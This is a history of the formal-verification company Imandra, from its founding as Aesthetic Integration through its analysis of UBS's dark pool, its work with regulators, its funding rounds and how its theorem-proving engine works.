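# The history of Imandra, from Aesthetic Integration to Imandra Inc.

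## The founders and the idea, 2004 to 2014

Imandra is a software company in Austin, Texas, that sells tools for proving mathematically how other software behaves. Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore founded it in London in 2014 as Aesthetic Integration. Ignatovich was a former Deutsche Bank trader, and Passmore was a researcher in automated reasoning (software that finds or checks logical proofs with little or no human help). They began with the systems that banks and exchanges use to trade shares. In June 2025, Imandra (2025) announced a platform through which AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can use its reasoning tools.

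Both lines of business use the same kind of program, a prover, which takes a precise description of a system and works out whether that system can ever behave in a given way. A bank can use it to examine the rules of a trading venue. A developer can have a language model pass the logical part of a problem to the prover, because the model composes its answers from statistical patterns, which don't guarantee sound logic. Ignatovich drew the same contrast between statistics and logic while the company still worked only in finance. In an early profile, QA Financial's *Modelling dark pools with maths*, he explained that his firm worked out whether a violation could happen at all, rather than estimating how likely it was.

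### Proof and testing

Formal verification means proving by mathematical logic that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A program that builds or checks such proofs is a theorem prover. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) explained formal verification in *Creating Safe and Fair Markets*, a white paper for the financial industry, using the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers into ascending order. A tester can run the function on a million lists, but there are infinitely many, and the function may fail on one that nobody tried.

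To prove that a function sorts correctly, one must first define correct sorting, and two properties are enough. The output must always be in ascending order and be a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same numbers, each the same number of times. Both properties are necessary, because a function that always returned an empty list would have the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would have the second.

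Induction then proves the properties for all lists at once. The base case shows that they hold for the empty list. The induction step assumes that they hold for an arbitrary list X and shows that they still hold when a number n is added to the front of X. Since every finite list can be built by adding numbers to the empty list, these two steps cover them all. Suppose the function sorts the longer list by sorting X and then inserting n just before the first number that is at least as large. If the sorted X is in order, the new list is too, and it has exactly one more number. This reasoning uses only the symbols n and X, so it doesn't depend on their values.

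If the function is faulty, the attempted proof can yield a counterexample, a concrete input that a programmer can run to see the property fail. A sorting function that dropped duplicates, for example, would turn the list 2, 2 into the list 2, which is sorted but is not a permutation of the input. The white paper presents counterexamples as something the software derives automatically. This is slightly overstated as a general claim, because a prover may also fail to prove a true property by trying the wrong argument. A proof covers only the properties and the design that somebody wrote down, so if the programmer forgot to require a permutation, a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

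The founders' main financial example was the dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display orders before they trade. Ignatovich and Passmore asked how a bank could prove that its pool would never favour the bank's own trading desk over an outside investor. The pool needs some information about its clients, for instance to respect limits they have set, so the bank cannot solve the problem by withholding that information. It has to prove that the information never changes a match to a client's disadvantage, whatever orders arrive. In 2015 the company analysed the design of UBS's dark pool with these methods.

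### Two students from Austin

Ignatovich and Passmore met in 2004 at the University of Texas at Austin and soon became roommates, according to Lorek, the publisher of Silicon Hills News. Krishnaraj (2020) writes in *Undergraduate Experience Prepares Alumnus to Launch Startup* that they got a basement office in the computer science building and furnished it with servers and a record player. Passmore worked there on computer science and mathematical logic, and Ignatovich worked on applications in finance. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the most influential theorem provers, taught and advised them both.

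Ignatovich graduated in 2007 with degrees in computer science and finance and joined Deutsche Bank in New York as a quantitative analyst. Two years later the bank moved him to London, where he eventually ran its central risk trading desk, which centralised the bank's dealing in shares. He also holds a master's degree in finance from the London School of Economics, according to FIX Trading Community's *Denis Ignatovich*. The desk relied on a large, constantly changing body of code, and he was responsible if anything went wrong. He told Krishnaraj that he spent much of his time checking unusual cases by hand.

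Passmore took a degree in mathematics, spent a year studying logic in the Netherlands and then began a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh. His thesis, *Combined Decision Procedures for Nonlinear Arithmetics, Real and Complex* (Passmore, 2011), concerns formulas in which unknowns are multiplied together. A decision procedure is an algorithm that determines whether any given statement of a certain kind is true. Alfred Tarski had shown decades earlier that one exists for such formulas over the real numbers, so in principle a computer can answer any question in elementary algebra or geometry.

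In practice, the procedure can require a prohibitive amount of computation. For some families of formulas with n variables, it must produce a result whose length grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 when n is 4 and more than four billion when n is 5. Several faster procedures are sound, meaning that their answers are right, but they sometimes return no answer. Passmore built a system, RAHD, that applies them in combination, and he showed how a slow but complete procedure could use the fast ones to skip slow steps. This work is relevant to trading because the value of an order is a price times a quantity. The 2015 white paper lists nonlinear arithmetic among the areas where financial algorithms called for new techniques.

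Accounts differ on where he worked for the next three years. The University of Edinburgh's *Grant Passmore, Informatics alumnus and AI innovator, goes from strength to strength* (2019) lists him as a research associate at Edinburgh from 2011 to 2014, while Lorek and Krishnaraj both place him at Cambridge. The likeliest explanation is that the two universities jointly held the grant for his research post. In his thesis acknowledgements, Passmore writes that he finished the thesis at Cambridge after taking up a post on that grant. He was certainly teaching at Cambridge in early 2012, when he gave a mathematics course on decision methods, according to his home page there.

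### The Boyer-Moore provers and the Pentium bug

The founders present their company as an heir to their teachers' work, which began in Edinburgh in 1971. In an archive at UT Austin, Moore recalls that he and Boyer wanted a prover suited to programs, and that the general-purpose provers of the day worked badly for this. According to UT Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*, they used the programming language Lisp as a logic, so a function's definition was both a program to run and a fact to reason from. The prover simplified a statement by running its functions on symbols instead of values, and when it got stuck, it tried induction.

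One of their first theorems was about joining lists, and the founders' white paper uses a similar one. Here x ++ y means the list x followed by the list y. Two rules define it: [] ++ y = y, where [] is the empty list, and (h :: t) ++ y = h :: (t ++ y), where h :: t is the list with first element h and remainder t. The theorem is that (x ++ y) ++ z always equals x ++ (y ++ z). A prover cannot simplify x ++ y while x is unknown, because both rules depend on the form of the first list, and this suggests using induction on x.

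If x is empty, both sides reduce to y ++ z. If x is h :: t, the left side becomes h :: ((t ++ y) ++ z). The induction hypothesis turns this into h :: (t ++ (y ++ z)), which is the right side. Ignatovich and Passmore point out that induction on y would have been the wrong choice, although the theorem is true. Much of the skill in automating induction lies in choosing the right variable.

In 1974 Boyer and Moore let the prover use theorems it had already proved as rules for simplifying new ones. It could now prove much harder theorems, but it was no longer fully automatic, since a user had to choose the intermediate theorems, or lemmas, that would lead to them. The user could not make it accept a false lemma. Users later proved that RSA encryption can be reversed (1983) and checked Gödel's incompleteness theorem (1986). The prover's home-made Lisp was too slow for industry, however, so in 1989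 Boyer and Moore started again with a subset of the standard language Common Lisp and created ACL2. *Industrial Use of ACL2* (Moore and Heule, 2017) recounts that Boyer eventually left the project and Matt Kaufmann became Moore's co-author.

A fault in Intel's Pentium processor brought these methods to wide notice. In 1994 the chip turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions because the table it used for dividing was missing entries. Intel blamed a faulty script for the loss of five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) puts the number at 16, of which five trigger the bug, and traces them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. The founders' figures for the loss range from about $450 million to nearly $500 million.

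Intel's rival AMD was then designing the K5, its first processor in the Pentium's class, and had not yet manufactured it. In May 1995 it hired Computational Logic, Inc., an Austin firm, to use a computer to check a proof that the chip's division algorithm was correct. Brock, Kaufmann and Moore describe the work in *ACL2 Theorems about Commercial Microprocessors*. To divide p by d, the chip looks up a rough value for 1/d and refines it twice with a variant of the Newton-Raphson method, which replaces an estimate s by s(2 − s·d). In exact arithmetic each round squares the relative error, so an error of one part in a hundred shrinks to one in ten thousand. The chip then uses the refined value to compute four pieces of the quotient and adds them up.

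Moore, Kaufmann and Tom Lynch, the algorithm's designer at AMD, proved that the result equals the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for all floating-point inputs the chip accepts with a nonzero divisor. The proof required more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas. The team finished it nine weeks after first seeing the code and found no bugs. The theorem did not cover special values such as infinities, but Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) note in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* that exhaustive testing did.

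The founders simplify this story. In Lorek's account, Passmore said that AMD hired mathematicians including Boyer and Moore to help fix its chip design. But Brock and colleagues do not name Boyer as one of the principals, and the division algorithm needed no fixing. It was the chip's square-root code that later had to be repaired. David Russinoff, who had moved from Computational Logic to AMD, tried to prove that code correct and exposed a bug that testing had missed. AMD changed the code, and he then proved the new version correct.

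In *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (2020), Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues call the Imandra engine's method of induction "deeply inspired by" Boyer and Moore. Other parts come from different research, including Passmore's work with Leonardo de Moura of Microsoft on solvers for logical and arithmetical constraints. The founders also wanted to break with the tradition's reliance on experts. Brock and colleagues described their results as "heavy duty proofs" that demanded expertise in logic, engineering and the prover itself, with a person finding the argument and the machine filling in the steps. Ignatovich and Passmore intended to sell to engineers who had no such training.

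### Markets as autopilots

Both men were in Britain in 2012, when trading systems were failing publicly. On 1 August that year Knight Capital, then the largest trader in US equities, lost $460 million because of defective code on one of its servers. In *Mathematically Verifying Algorithms*, Ignatovich and Passmore write that their idea took shape around that loss and the failed share offering of BATS, an exchange operator. A year after Knight's loss, a fault at Goldman Sachs caused a run of erroneous trades. Krishnaraj puts the losses from those trades at more than $100 million.

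Passmore was then researching methods for verifying the safety of autopilots. The work in his publication list at the University of Cambridge is mostly on the nonlinear arithmetic such verification depends on, with some on tools for systems that combine digital control with physical motion. The founders argued that a trading algorithm is like an autopilot because it makes critical decisions continuously, without a person approving each one, and may meet more situations than anyone could simulate. Aviation regulators already recognised formal methods as evidence of safety, while finance, in the founders' view, ran comparable risks but relied on tests.

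The comparison is strongest for design errors, where a rule that looks sensible has consequences nobody foresaw. It is weaker for the incident the founders cite most. Ignatovich told Krishnaraj that firms failed because someone committed a bad line of code or misconfigured something, but a proof about a design cannot show that a server is running the wrong software. The remedy in the white paper is to generate tests from the verified design and run them on the production system. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the tests are again finite in number.

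Aviation also had agreed safety requirements, whereas the rules of a trading venue existed mainly as prose. Ignatovich saw this as one of the problems the company would fix. "Algorithms should be described using mathematics, not English prose," he told QA Financial. Passmore said finance had started late because trading systems needed different mathematics from chips, and that this mathematics had only recently become available. Brock and colleagues had attributed the slow uptake among chip makers in the 1990s to design teams' lack of skills and to provers that did not fit into the tools engineers already used.

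In a 2015 white paper, the founders were still urging regulators to adopt formal verification, and they complained that rules requiring tests did not define how much testing was enough. This casts doubt on another account of the company's origins, *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a case study by the community behind OCaml, the programming language Imandra uses. The case study traces the company's opportunity to rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, which it says required mathematical proof that algorithms were correct.

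They planned to sell a program that would translate an engineer's code into logic and answer questions about it, such as whether any sequence of inputs could make a trading platform produce a trade at a negative price. Aesthetic Integration Limited was incorporated on 7 May 2014, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for AESTHETIC INTEGRATION LIMITED (09028072)*. Passmore resigned from Cambridge that year to work on the Imandra engine full time, and Ignatovich left his job at the bank soon after.

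## Aesthetic Integration and the trading venues, 2015 to 2017

In their white paper of 2 April 2015, Ignatovich and Passmore described a product for analysing trading systems and a plan for changing how regulators oversee them. The product combined the Imandra engine with the Imandra Modelling Language (IML), in which a user describes a system such as a trading venue. The core of IML is a subset of OCaml, so a compiler can turn an IML model into a fast program that processes real orders. IML also has a formal semantics, which translates every program exactly into mathematical axioms that the engine reasons from. The same text is therefore both a working simulator of the venue and the object of the proofs, so nobody has to check that a separate simulator and model agree.

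The company supplied generic models of venues and order routers, so users had to write only the rules specific to a particular venue. When the engine found a counterexample, it could convert the result into a series of FIX messages (a standard format for sending orders) that engineers could replay on the real system.

### Present uses and long-term vision

In the white paper, the founders separated what the engine could already do from a "long-term vision" that they called more speculative. They wrote that in 2015 a regulator could encode rules that set definite limits, such as a maximum order size or a ban on short-selling a restricted share, and then check whether a model of a venue obeyed them or whether one rule always implied another. A firm could model the most critical parts of its own systems and prove properties of them. The founders repeatedly added that this work would happen "in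 consultation with Aesthetic Integration", which suggests that the product still came with a good deal of consulting.

In the long-term vision, formal models would replace prose in communication between firms and regulators. Venues would file models of their systems, and regulators would publish their rules as formal properties. Before adopting a rule, a regulator could check it against every venue's model to see which would fail and why. Firms would submit proofs of compliance that a third party could check, without revealing the trade secrets in their production code. This required regulators and competing firms to adopt formal models together, which a small software company could encourage but not bring about.

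Testing was a more immediate use, and the founders proposed a way to measure how much testing was enough. The engine can divide a model's infinitely many inputs into a finite number of regions, so that the model follows the same logic for every input in a region. Suppose a venue rejects any buy order above 1,000 shares and executes the rest only if they offer at least $10. Its inputs fall into three regions, so one test from each is enough to exercise every rule. Ignatovich and Passmore counted more than 400,000 such regions for one fairness property of a simple exchange.

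The slides for a later talk, *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (Passmore, 2017), call the method principal region decomposition. An algorithm from algebra divides space into regions where no polynomial in a given set changes sign, and the method extends this algorithm to programs. The resulting tests have definite coverage only of the model, so they can all miss a fault that occurs where the production software makes a distinction the model lacks.

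### The SEC's case against UBS

The founders' main example was a dark pool run by the Swiss bank UBS. In January 2015 UBS agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a little over $14 million, made up of a $12 million penalty, $2.24 million in surrendered gains and $0.24 million in interest. UBS neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC (2015) described the pool as the largest of its kind for US shares in the second quarter of 2014, when it handled trades worth more than $416 billion.

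One of the two main complaints concerned orders priced in fractions of a cent. US venues may not accept or rank such orders for shares at $1 or more, because they let a trader get ahead of others for a trivial sum. UBS accepted hundreds of millions of them between May 2008 and March 2011. Many came from an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which added a chosen percentage of the gap between the best buying and selling prices in the market. If those prices were $50.00 and $50.02, a buyer who added 10 per cent of the gap would bid $50.002 and go ahead of everyone bidding $50.00. UBS pitched it almost exclusively to high-frequency traders and to market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell. Tens of millions of other illegal orders came from technical faults, mostly a coding error in the software that routed UBS's orders.

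The other main complaint was that UBS had hidden a restriction on who could trade with whom. From March 2010, clients who paid to use UBS's trading algorithms could avoid trading with firms the bank had labelled "non-natural", most or all of them market makers and high-frequency traders. UBS did not tell all its subscribers about the restriction until July 2012.

Ignatovich and Passmore attributed problems like these largely to the industry's lack of tools for analysing algorithms. The SEC's findings support this only in part, because much of the misconduct involved behaviour that people inside UBS already understood. The bank's user manual used an illegal price, $50.002, to illustrate PrimaryPegPlus. Employees debated whether to disclose the trading restriction, and one argued against disclosure because it would raise too many questions. When a compliance officer asked for a fix to one of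 the technical faults, a colleague proposed waiting for a replacement system.

### Encoding the dark pool

The founders' analysis, *Case Study* (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015), was part of their entry in a competition that UBS was running. They worked from the bank's Form ATS, the document in which a dark pool describes its operations to the SEC. These forms were filed confidentially, but UBS had put its form of 1 June 2015 on its website. The model was about 800 lines of IML long. In a letter that November, Aesthetic Integration (2015) told the SEC that the model had taken less than a week to write.

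The venue handled firm orders, which can trade immediately, and conditional indications, which let a client signal interest and wait for an invitation to trade. Some orders had a fixed price limit, and others were pegged to the best prices in the wider market. The founders had to specify how to price every type before the engine would accept the model as complete, so they had to settle points that a reader of the prose could skip.

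They then wrote four verification goals, which were properties for the engine to prove or refute. One was a ban on sub-penny prices. It required that, whatever state the venue starts in, no order left in the book has an illegal price once the venue has processed all messages and made all possible trades. This goal covers infinitely many combinations of orders and settings.

Another goal was meant to expose hidden trading restrictions. It compares two states of the venue, S₁ and S₂, each with a best buy order and a best sell order. The goal is that if the two states match on every restriction declared in the form, either both pairs of orders trade or neither does. UBS's old rule against "non-natural" firms would violate this, because two states could differ only in whether the seller has that label, and a trade would occur in only one of them.

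However, the engine could find such a violation only if the model included the hidden rule, and a model based on the bank's public description would have left it out. The founders' remedy was to run the executable model on the venue's historical data and look for differences. This could have revealed the restriction only to someone with access to the trading records. The case study explains how to state these two goals but reports no proof of either. The two remaining goals, on the ranking of orders, failed.

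### A ranking with no first place

A venue keeps its orders in a queue, so it needs a rule for which of any two orders comes first. The rule must be transitive: if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A must outrank C. When the founders encoded UBS's ranking rules, the engine reported within two seconds that the ranking was not transitive. They asked for a counterexample and got three orders, each with an effective price (the price at which it could trade) of 10.0.

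| Order | Kind | Time received | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm | 237 | Irrelevant here |
| 2 | Conditional | 237 | Larger than order 3 |
| 3 | Conditional | 236 | Smaller than order 2 |

Order 1 outranks order 2 by the tie-break rule, which puts firm orders ahead of conditional ones with the same price and time. Order 2 outranks order 3 by the quantity rule, which ranks conditional orders by price, then size, then time. But order 3 outranks order 1 by time priority, because it arrived earlier at the same price.

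No queue can satisfy all three rules, because whichever order stands first, another outranks it. A sorting program would still produce a queue, but the result would depend on incidental details of processing, such as which order the program handled first. Suppose the program inserts each new order just ahead of the first one it outranks, and order 3 is already in the queue when orders 1 and 2 arrive together. If the program handles order 1 first, the queue becomes 3, 1 and then 2, 3, 1. If it handles order 2 first, the queue becomes 2, 3 and then 1, 2, 3. A different client gets first place in each case, and neither client could have predicted the result from the rules.

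The circle can also occur when all three orders arrive at different times. In a notebook that Imandra later published with a runnable version of the model, the engine's first counterexample included a negative market price. The founders added conditions to make the example more realistic, and the engine found another in 0.028 seconds. In the new example, a smaller conditional order arrives at time 0, a firm order at time 1 and a larger conditional order at time 2. The smaller conditional order ranks ahead of the firm order because it arrived earlier, the firm order ranks ahead of the larger conditional order for the same reason, and the larger conditional order ranks ahead of the smaller one because of its size. The conditions were still incomplete, since the smaller order has no shares left to trade, but the circle would remain if each conditional order had one more share. It arises because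 two conditional orders are ranked by size, but a conditional order and a firm one are ranked by time.

The last verification goal was that nobody could jump the queue. If two orders have the same size, arrival time and trading restrictions, the one with the better or equal price should trade first. The engine refuted this too, because of an option that clients could choose for orders pegged to the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Suppose the midpoint is $10.05 and a buyer's pegged order has a limit of $10.00. By default the order can trade at $10.00, but with the option selected it waits and can lose its turn. Clients chose the option themselves and the form documented it, so the counterexample was more a sign of an exception missing from the goal than of unfairness in the venue.

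### The claim that UBS and the SEC had missed a flaw

Four years later the University of Edinburgh reported that the company had found a fundamental flaw in the dark pool's design that neither the bank nor the SEC had detected. The case study supports a narrower claim, since it covers only the published description. Ignatovich and Passmore wrote that they had not consulted UBS and had no knowledge of the running system. They also warned that the form was ambiguous and that their model might differ from what UBS intended.

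The quantity rule is the weakest point. In the passage of the form that Imandra reproduces in the notebook, size affects the sequence in which the venue sends invitations to conditional orders. The founders also used this rule to rank those orders in the book. If UBS handled invitations separately and otherwise ranked orders by price and time, the ranking would not be circular. Order 3 would come first, then order 1, then order 2.

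The founders anticipated part of this objection, writing that it would also be a major problem if the real system worked differently from the form. This is true if they read the form correctly, but they may not have. They did show that a careful reader could derive an impossible ranking from the bank's description. That is a defect in a document meant to tell a regulator how a venue works, even if the software was sound.

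The reference to the SEC is also misleading, because it implies that investigators examined this text and overlooked the problem. The SEC's case concerned conduct between 2008 and 2012, and it was settled almost five months before the date of UBS's form.

### The prize and the regulators

The competition was the UBS Future of Finance Challenge, for ideas that could transform banking. UBS (2015) chose Aesthetic Integration as one of three winners from 15 finalists at the London regional round in November. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics alumnus wins global final*, the other two winners, AimBrain and Cryptosense, were also founded by its informatics alumni. Aesthetic Integration won first place and $50,000 at the global final in Zurich on 10 December. Finextra's *UBS crowns winners in Future of Finance competition* reports more than 600 participants from 52 countries,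 and the company puts the number at 620.

The prize was notable because the entry criticised the host's own dark pool, but it did not confirm the analysis. The judges, who included members of UBS's executive board, heard pitches after a day of coaching. In its announcement, UBS (2015) did not mention a flaw, but said that it wanted to help the winners commercialise their ideas. A week later, *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning* (Basar, 2015) reported that the company was working with several large financial institutions, without naming them.

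Meanwhile the founders were urging regulators to adopt the long-term vision. They had lectured at SEC headquarters on 6 April 2015, four days after the date of the white paper. In the November letter, Aesthetic Integration commented on an application by IEX, a trading venue, to become a stock exchange. The founders proposed that IEX file its rules as a model written in a language such as IML, run the model against its trading data every day, and report any deviation to the SEC. They estimated that somebody who knew the system could write the model within a month.

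They made a more general proposal to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, which was considering whether exchanges should describe their systems in plain English. Aesthetic Integration (2016) argued that plain English was the wrong format, since nobody could run it, test software against it or automatically check that it matched the real system. The letter instead proposed a "Precise Specification", in which an exchange would disclose enough for an outsider to write a simulator that behaves in the same way as the venue. This would give trading firms much more than a prose summary. But the regulator wanted plain English so that people without technical skills could understand the rules, and a formal model alone would not help them. The founders' white paper partly addressed this by proposing to generate readable documentation from the model.

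The SEC continued to hear from the company. Its file of *Comments on Proposed Rule*, on new disclosures for dark pools, records a meeting between SEC staff and the company in May 2018. Prose nevertheless seems to have remained the usual format for these disclosures. In Mondaq's *FIF Offers Recommendations on Streamlining Form ATS-N Filings*, an industry group proposes a far smaller change than executable models, asking the SEC to let dark pools use tables, charts and bullet points where narrative text does not suit the information.

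### Investors and smart contracts

The prize helped the company raise money. In *Google's Schindler Invests in UK Automated Reasoning Startup* (Basar, 2016), Passmore said that the venture capital firm KRW Schindler contacted the company about a month after the win. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, backed KRW Schindler. By August 2016 Aesthetic Integration had raised £1 million in a seed round, an early investment in a young company. David Rosskamp, a partner at KRW Schindler, said the firm was attracted by a platform that people without doctorates could use and that could spread beyond finance, for example to self-driving cars.

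Rosskamp also saw a use in smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. In 2016 attackers exploited loopholes in the contracts of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and took digital tokens worth millions of dollars. Passmore argued that developers had been writing such contracts as casually as web apps, when they should have treated them like safety-critical control systems.

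The company responded with Imandra Contracts. Its press release, published by Finextra as *Aesthetic Integration launches formal verification platform for smart contracts*, describes the platform as the first of its kind in the world. The company launched it at an Ethereum conference in Shanghai. The release gives the date as Tuesday, 20 October, but 20 October 2016 was a Thursday, and Passmore had told Basar to expect a September launch. Tuesday, 20 September fits both his statement and the company's promise of access from early October.

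The company was interested in smart contracts before the breach at The DAO gave a public example of the need to analyse them, although Basar presents the product as a result of the breach. In December 2015, Startupticker's *Two Swiss start-ups awarded at UBS Fintech Challenge* already listed smart contracts among the things the winning product could analyse.

Imandra Contracts was to check a contract at two levels. One analysis would determine whether the high-level design met its specification, and the other would examine the bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain executes. The second analysis addressed a weakness of the UBS work, where the founders had only a prose description and could not examine the software. Proving anything about bytecode requires a precise definition of what each instruction does. A formal model of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs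 the bytecode, provides these definitions, and a company web page, *AI Submits Reg AT Comment Letter*, links to its release.

The company was also preparing a product called Imandra Markets, which Ignatovich compared to an app store for mathematically precise specifications. Banks and venues would create and update the models and share them with their clients. The product was a commercial version of the white paper's exchange of formal models, and it did not have to wait for regulators. In August 2016 Ignatovich said the company was discussing a launch with a handful of major banks and connectivity firms.

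### Back among the theorem provers

On 25 August 2016 Passmore spoke at a theorem-proving conference in Nancy, France. It was his first talk on the subject to experts in the field, according to an attendee's report on the website Sketis. He described finance as a stack of algorithms, with venues at the bottom and trading strategies and portfolio management further up. He said the company had worked mainly on venues and invited the researchers to help formalise the rest. Users still operated the engine mostly by typing commands, so it was not yet the tool for traders and compliance officers promised in the white paper.

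The following year he spoke in Austin at a workshop on ACL2, his former teachers' prover. UBS was again his running example, but he also used the SIX Swiss Exchange to show that writing a correct verification goal can take several attempts. He wanted to prove that the exchange's matching rules did not use a client's identity to set prices. The natural approach is to show that two situations identical except for the client IDs must produce the same price. The engine found a counterexample, and Passmore used it to revise the formal description until the proof succeeded. Anyone who revises a property this way has to make sure that it still expresses the fairness the original was meant to capture. In his slides, he also said that top global investment banks were using the company's analysis of trading venues, but he did not name any.

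## A new name, a new headquarters and wider markets, 2018 to 2023

In 2017, Passmore's slides for the workshop in Austin still credited the Imandra engine to Aesthetic Integration. By 18 April 2019, when it announced a new investment, the company was calling itself Imandra Inc. Passmore told Lorek that the company had taken its product's name. The founders' reason is unclear, but the old name could be confused with artificial intelligence because the company used to shorten it to "AI". Imandra's website still lists headlines such as "AI Submits IEX Comment Letter".

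Imandra Inc. is an American company, separate from Aesthetic Integration Limited, which the founders set up in London in 2014 and which was still active under that name in 2025. A commercial record of Aesthetic Integration Limited lists a single shareholder but names both founders as the people who control the company. This suggests that they control it through another company that holds the shares. Imandra Inc. is the most likely candidate, but the record links the two companies only through Ignatovich, who holds a post in both.

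The British company's finances also fit this explanation. At the end of 2024 it had 25 employees, assets of about £404,000 and liabilities of £4.83 million. An independent firm of that size would struggle to borrow so much, but a parent company often funds a development office through loans.

Two other companies have kept the old name. Aesthetic Integration Research Limited, in Britain, also lists both founders. Aesthetic Integration Research Corporation, which has an address in Austin, won contracts from the US military in 2019 and 2020. Its exact relationship to Imandra Inc. is unclear, although it described the Imandra engine as its own product.

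### Austin and the seed round

The company moved its headquarters to Austin in early 2019, taking space in a shared office building near the university. Three of its ten employees worked there. Passmore told Lorek that the company had considered Silicon Valley and other places, but that Austin offered the best access to the people it needed because of the University of Texas. Ignatovich told Krishnaraj that he hoped the move would help the company grow in American markets.

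Money may have been another reason. In April 2019 the company raised a $5 million seed round, roughly four times what it had raised by 2016. One of the three lead investors, LiveOak Venture Partners, was an Austin firm that looked for Texas-based entrepreneurs. The other two, AlbionVC and IQ Capital, were British. According to AlbionVC's *Imandra raises $5m Seed funding round*, the company would use the money to grow in financial services and in applications to autonomous vehicles, robotics and machine learning, and it planned to hire in London, Edinburgh and Austin.

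Ignatovich called the product "industry-agnostic" in the announcement, and Robert Whitby-Smith of AlbionVC listed aerospace, defence and healthcare among the sectors that needed safer automation. Albion Technology & General VCT's *Interim Management Statement* (2021) records a further £64,000 investment in Imandra Inc. between July and September 2021. The fund said the company provided automated software testing and better training for neural networks, and did not mention finance.

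### How the engine looks for counterexamples

The company opened the engine to the public as a cloud service in 2018, under the trademark Reasoning as a Service. A program on the user's computer ran the models, while a server did the reasoning. By 2020, when Passmore and colleagues described the system, users could work in a browser notebook or in a common code editor, where the engine checked a document and underlined errors as they typed.

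The engine has one method for finding counterexamples and another for proving properties of infinitely many inputs. Both have to deal with recursive functions, whose definitions refer to themselves. An example is the factorial function, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to x:

fact(x) = x · fact(x − 1) if x > 1, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a user claims that fact(x) is never more than 10. The engine uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, to search for an x that breaks the claim. The solver starts without a definition of fact, so it could assign fact(x) the value 11. To prevent this, the engine forbids any solution that depends on a call to fact that it has not yet expanded.

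When the solver is not allowed to use fact(x), it finds no solution and returns the restriction responsible. The engine then replaces fact(x) with its definition. If x is 1 or less, the value is 1, which is not more than 10. If x is larger, the value depends on fact(x − 1), which the solver is now not allowed to use. The second expansion gives 2 for x = 2, the third gives 6 for x = 3, and the fourth gives 24 for x = 4, so the claim is false. Passmore and colleagues call this process unrolling.

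Unrolling can also prove some claims. If the user had claimed only that fact(x) is at most 10 when x is at most 3, the first three expansions would have covered every case. The solver would then find no solution even without the remaining prohibition, which proves the claim. In other cases the engine reaches its step limit, and the user learns only that it found no counterexample up to that point.

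### How it proves properties by induction

It is also true that fact(x) is always at least 1, but unrolling alone would never prove this different claim because each expansion leaves larger values of x to consider. Induction covers all of them. If x is 1 or less, fact(x) is 1. If x is greater than 1, the proof assumes that fact(x − 1) is at least 1. Multiplying fact(x − 1) by x gives fact(x), which is also at least 1 because x is greater than 1.

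The engine derives the form of this argument from its earlier proof that the function always terminates. It requires such a proof before accepting any function, and usually constructs it by finding a quantity that gets smaller with every recursive call. For fact, that quantity is x, which falls by 1 each time, so the natural induction assumes the property for x − 1 and proves it for x. Sometimes the quantity is less obvious. A function that pads a list to length n makes the list longer with each call, but the gap between n and the list's length shrinks.

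Like the Boyer-Moore provers, the engine tries induction only after simplifying the claim with lemmas it has already proved. Passmore and colleagues hoped that, with a good collection of lemmas, simplification alone would prove most useful theorems in a given field. The engine gives feedback on the collection, but somebody still has to build it, and that is the kind of skilled work the founders had wanted to spare their customers.

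Passmore and colleagues almost always try unrolling before induction, because models of real systems and claims about them usually contain mistakes, and there is no point in trying to prove something false. They illustrate this with a function that reverses a list. When they claimed that no list reverses to 5, 6, 7, the engine returned the counterexample 7, 6, 5 in 0.026 seconds. For the true claim that reversing a list twice restores it, unrolling found no counterexample within 25 steps, and induction proved the claim for lists of any length.

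The two methods also complement each other within a single proof. In the proof about reversing a list twice, the engine settled one intermediate goal by unrolling. It may also generalise a claim, since a more general claim is sometimes easier to prove by induction, but the new claim may be false. The engine uses a quick search for counterexamples to reject some of these false claims before trying to prove them.

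None of this is specific to finance. A model of a trading venue computes the venue's next state from its current state and an incoming message, and a model of a robot's controller can have the same form. The company's knowledge of markets was harder to transfer. In finance, the company already had generic models of venues, and regulators had published rules that it could turn into verification goals. In a new field, somebody would have to write the models and decide what counted as safe, and a model of a vehicle or robot would also need to represent its physical surroundings.

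### Goldman Sachs

The company's best-documented customer in these years was Goldman Sachs, although the evidence comes mostly from the company itself. Passmore told Lorek in April 2019 that the bank was a customer. *An Introduction to the Imandra Automated Reasoning System* (Passmore 2019), the abstract of a keynote talk that August, said that Goldman Sachs was "now public" about using the engine to design and audit some of its most complex trading algorithms.

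According to the OCaml community's case study, the work dates to 2017, when the company modelled the Auction Book of SIGMA X MTF, Goldman Sachs's European trading venue, and proved properties of its fairness and correctness. An auction book collects orders for a short time and then matches them together at one price. The bank later used the verified models in production, where they check trades in real time, according to the case study. If the date is right, the bank may have been one of the unnamed investment banks in Passmore's 2017 slides.

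The company told the US government much the same. In the record of a 2020 Air Force award, *The Imandra Automated Reasoning Engine*, it said that Goldman Sachs used the engine to model, verify and audit Sigma X. It described the bank as a "public sector" client, presumably meaning one that it could name publicly. Inventing a customer in a federal application would be a serious risk for a small firm, and the accounts agree on the venue, so the bank very probably did use the engine there. The accounts don't establish how much of the bank's other trading the engine covered or whether it found any serious faults.

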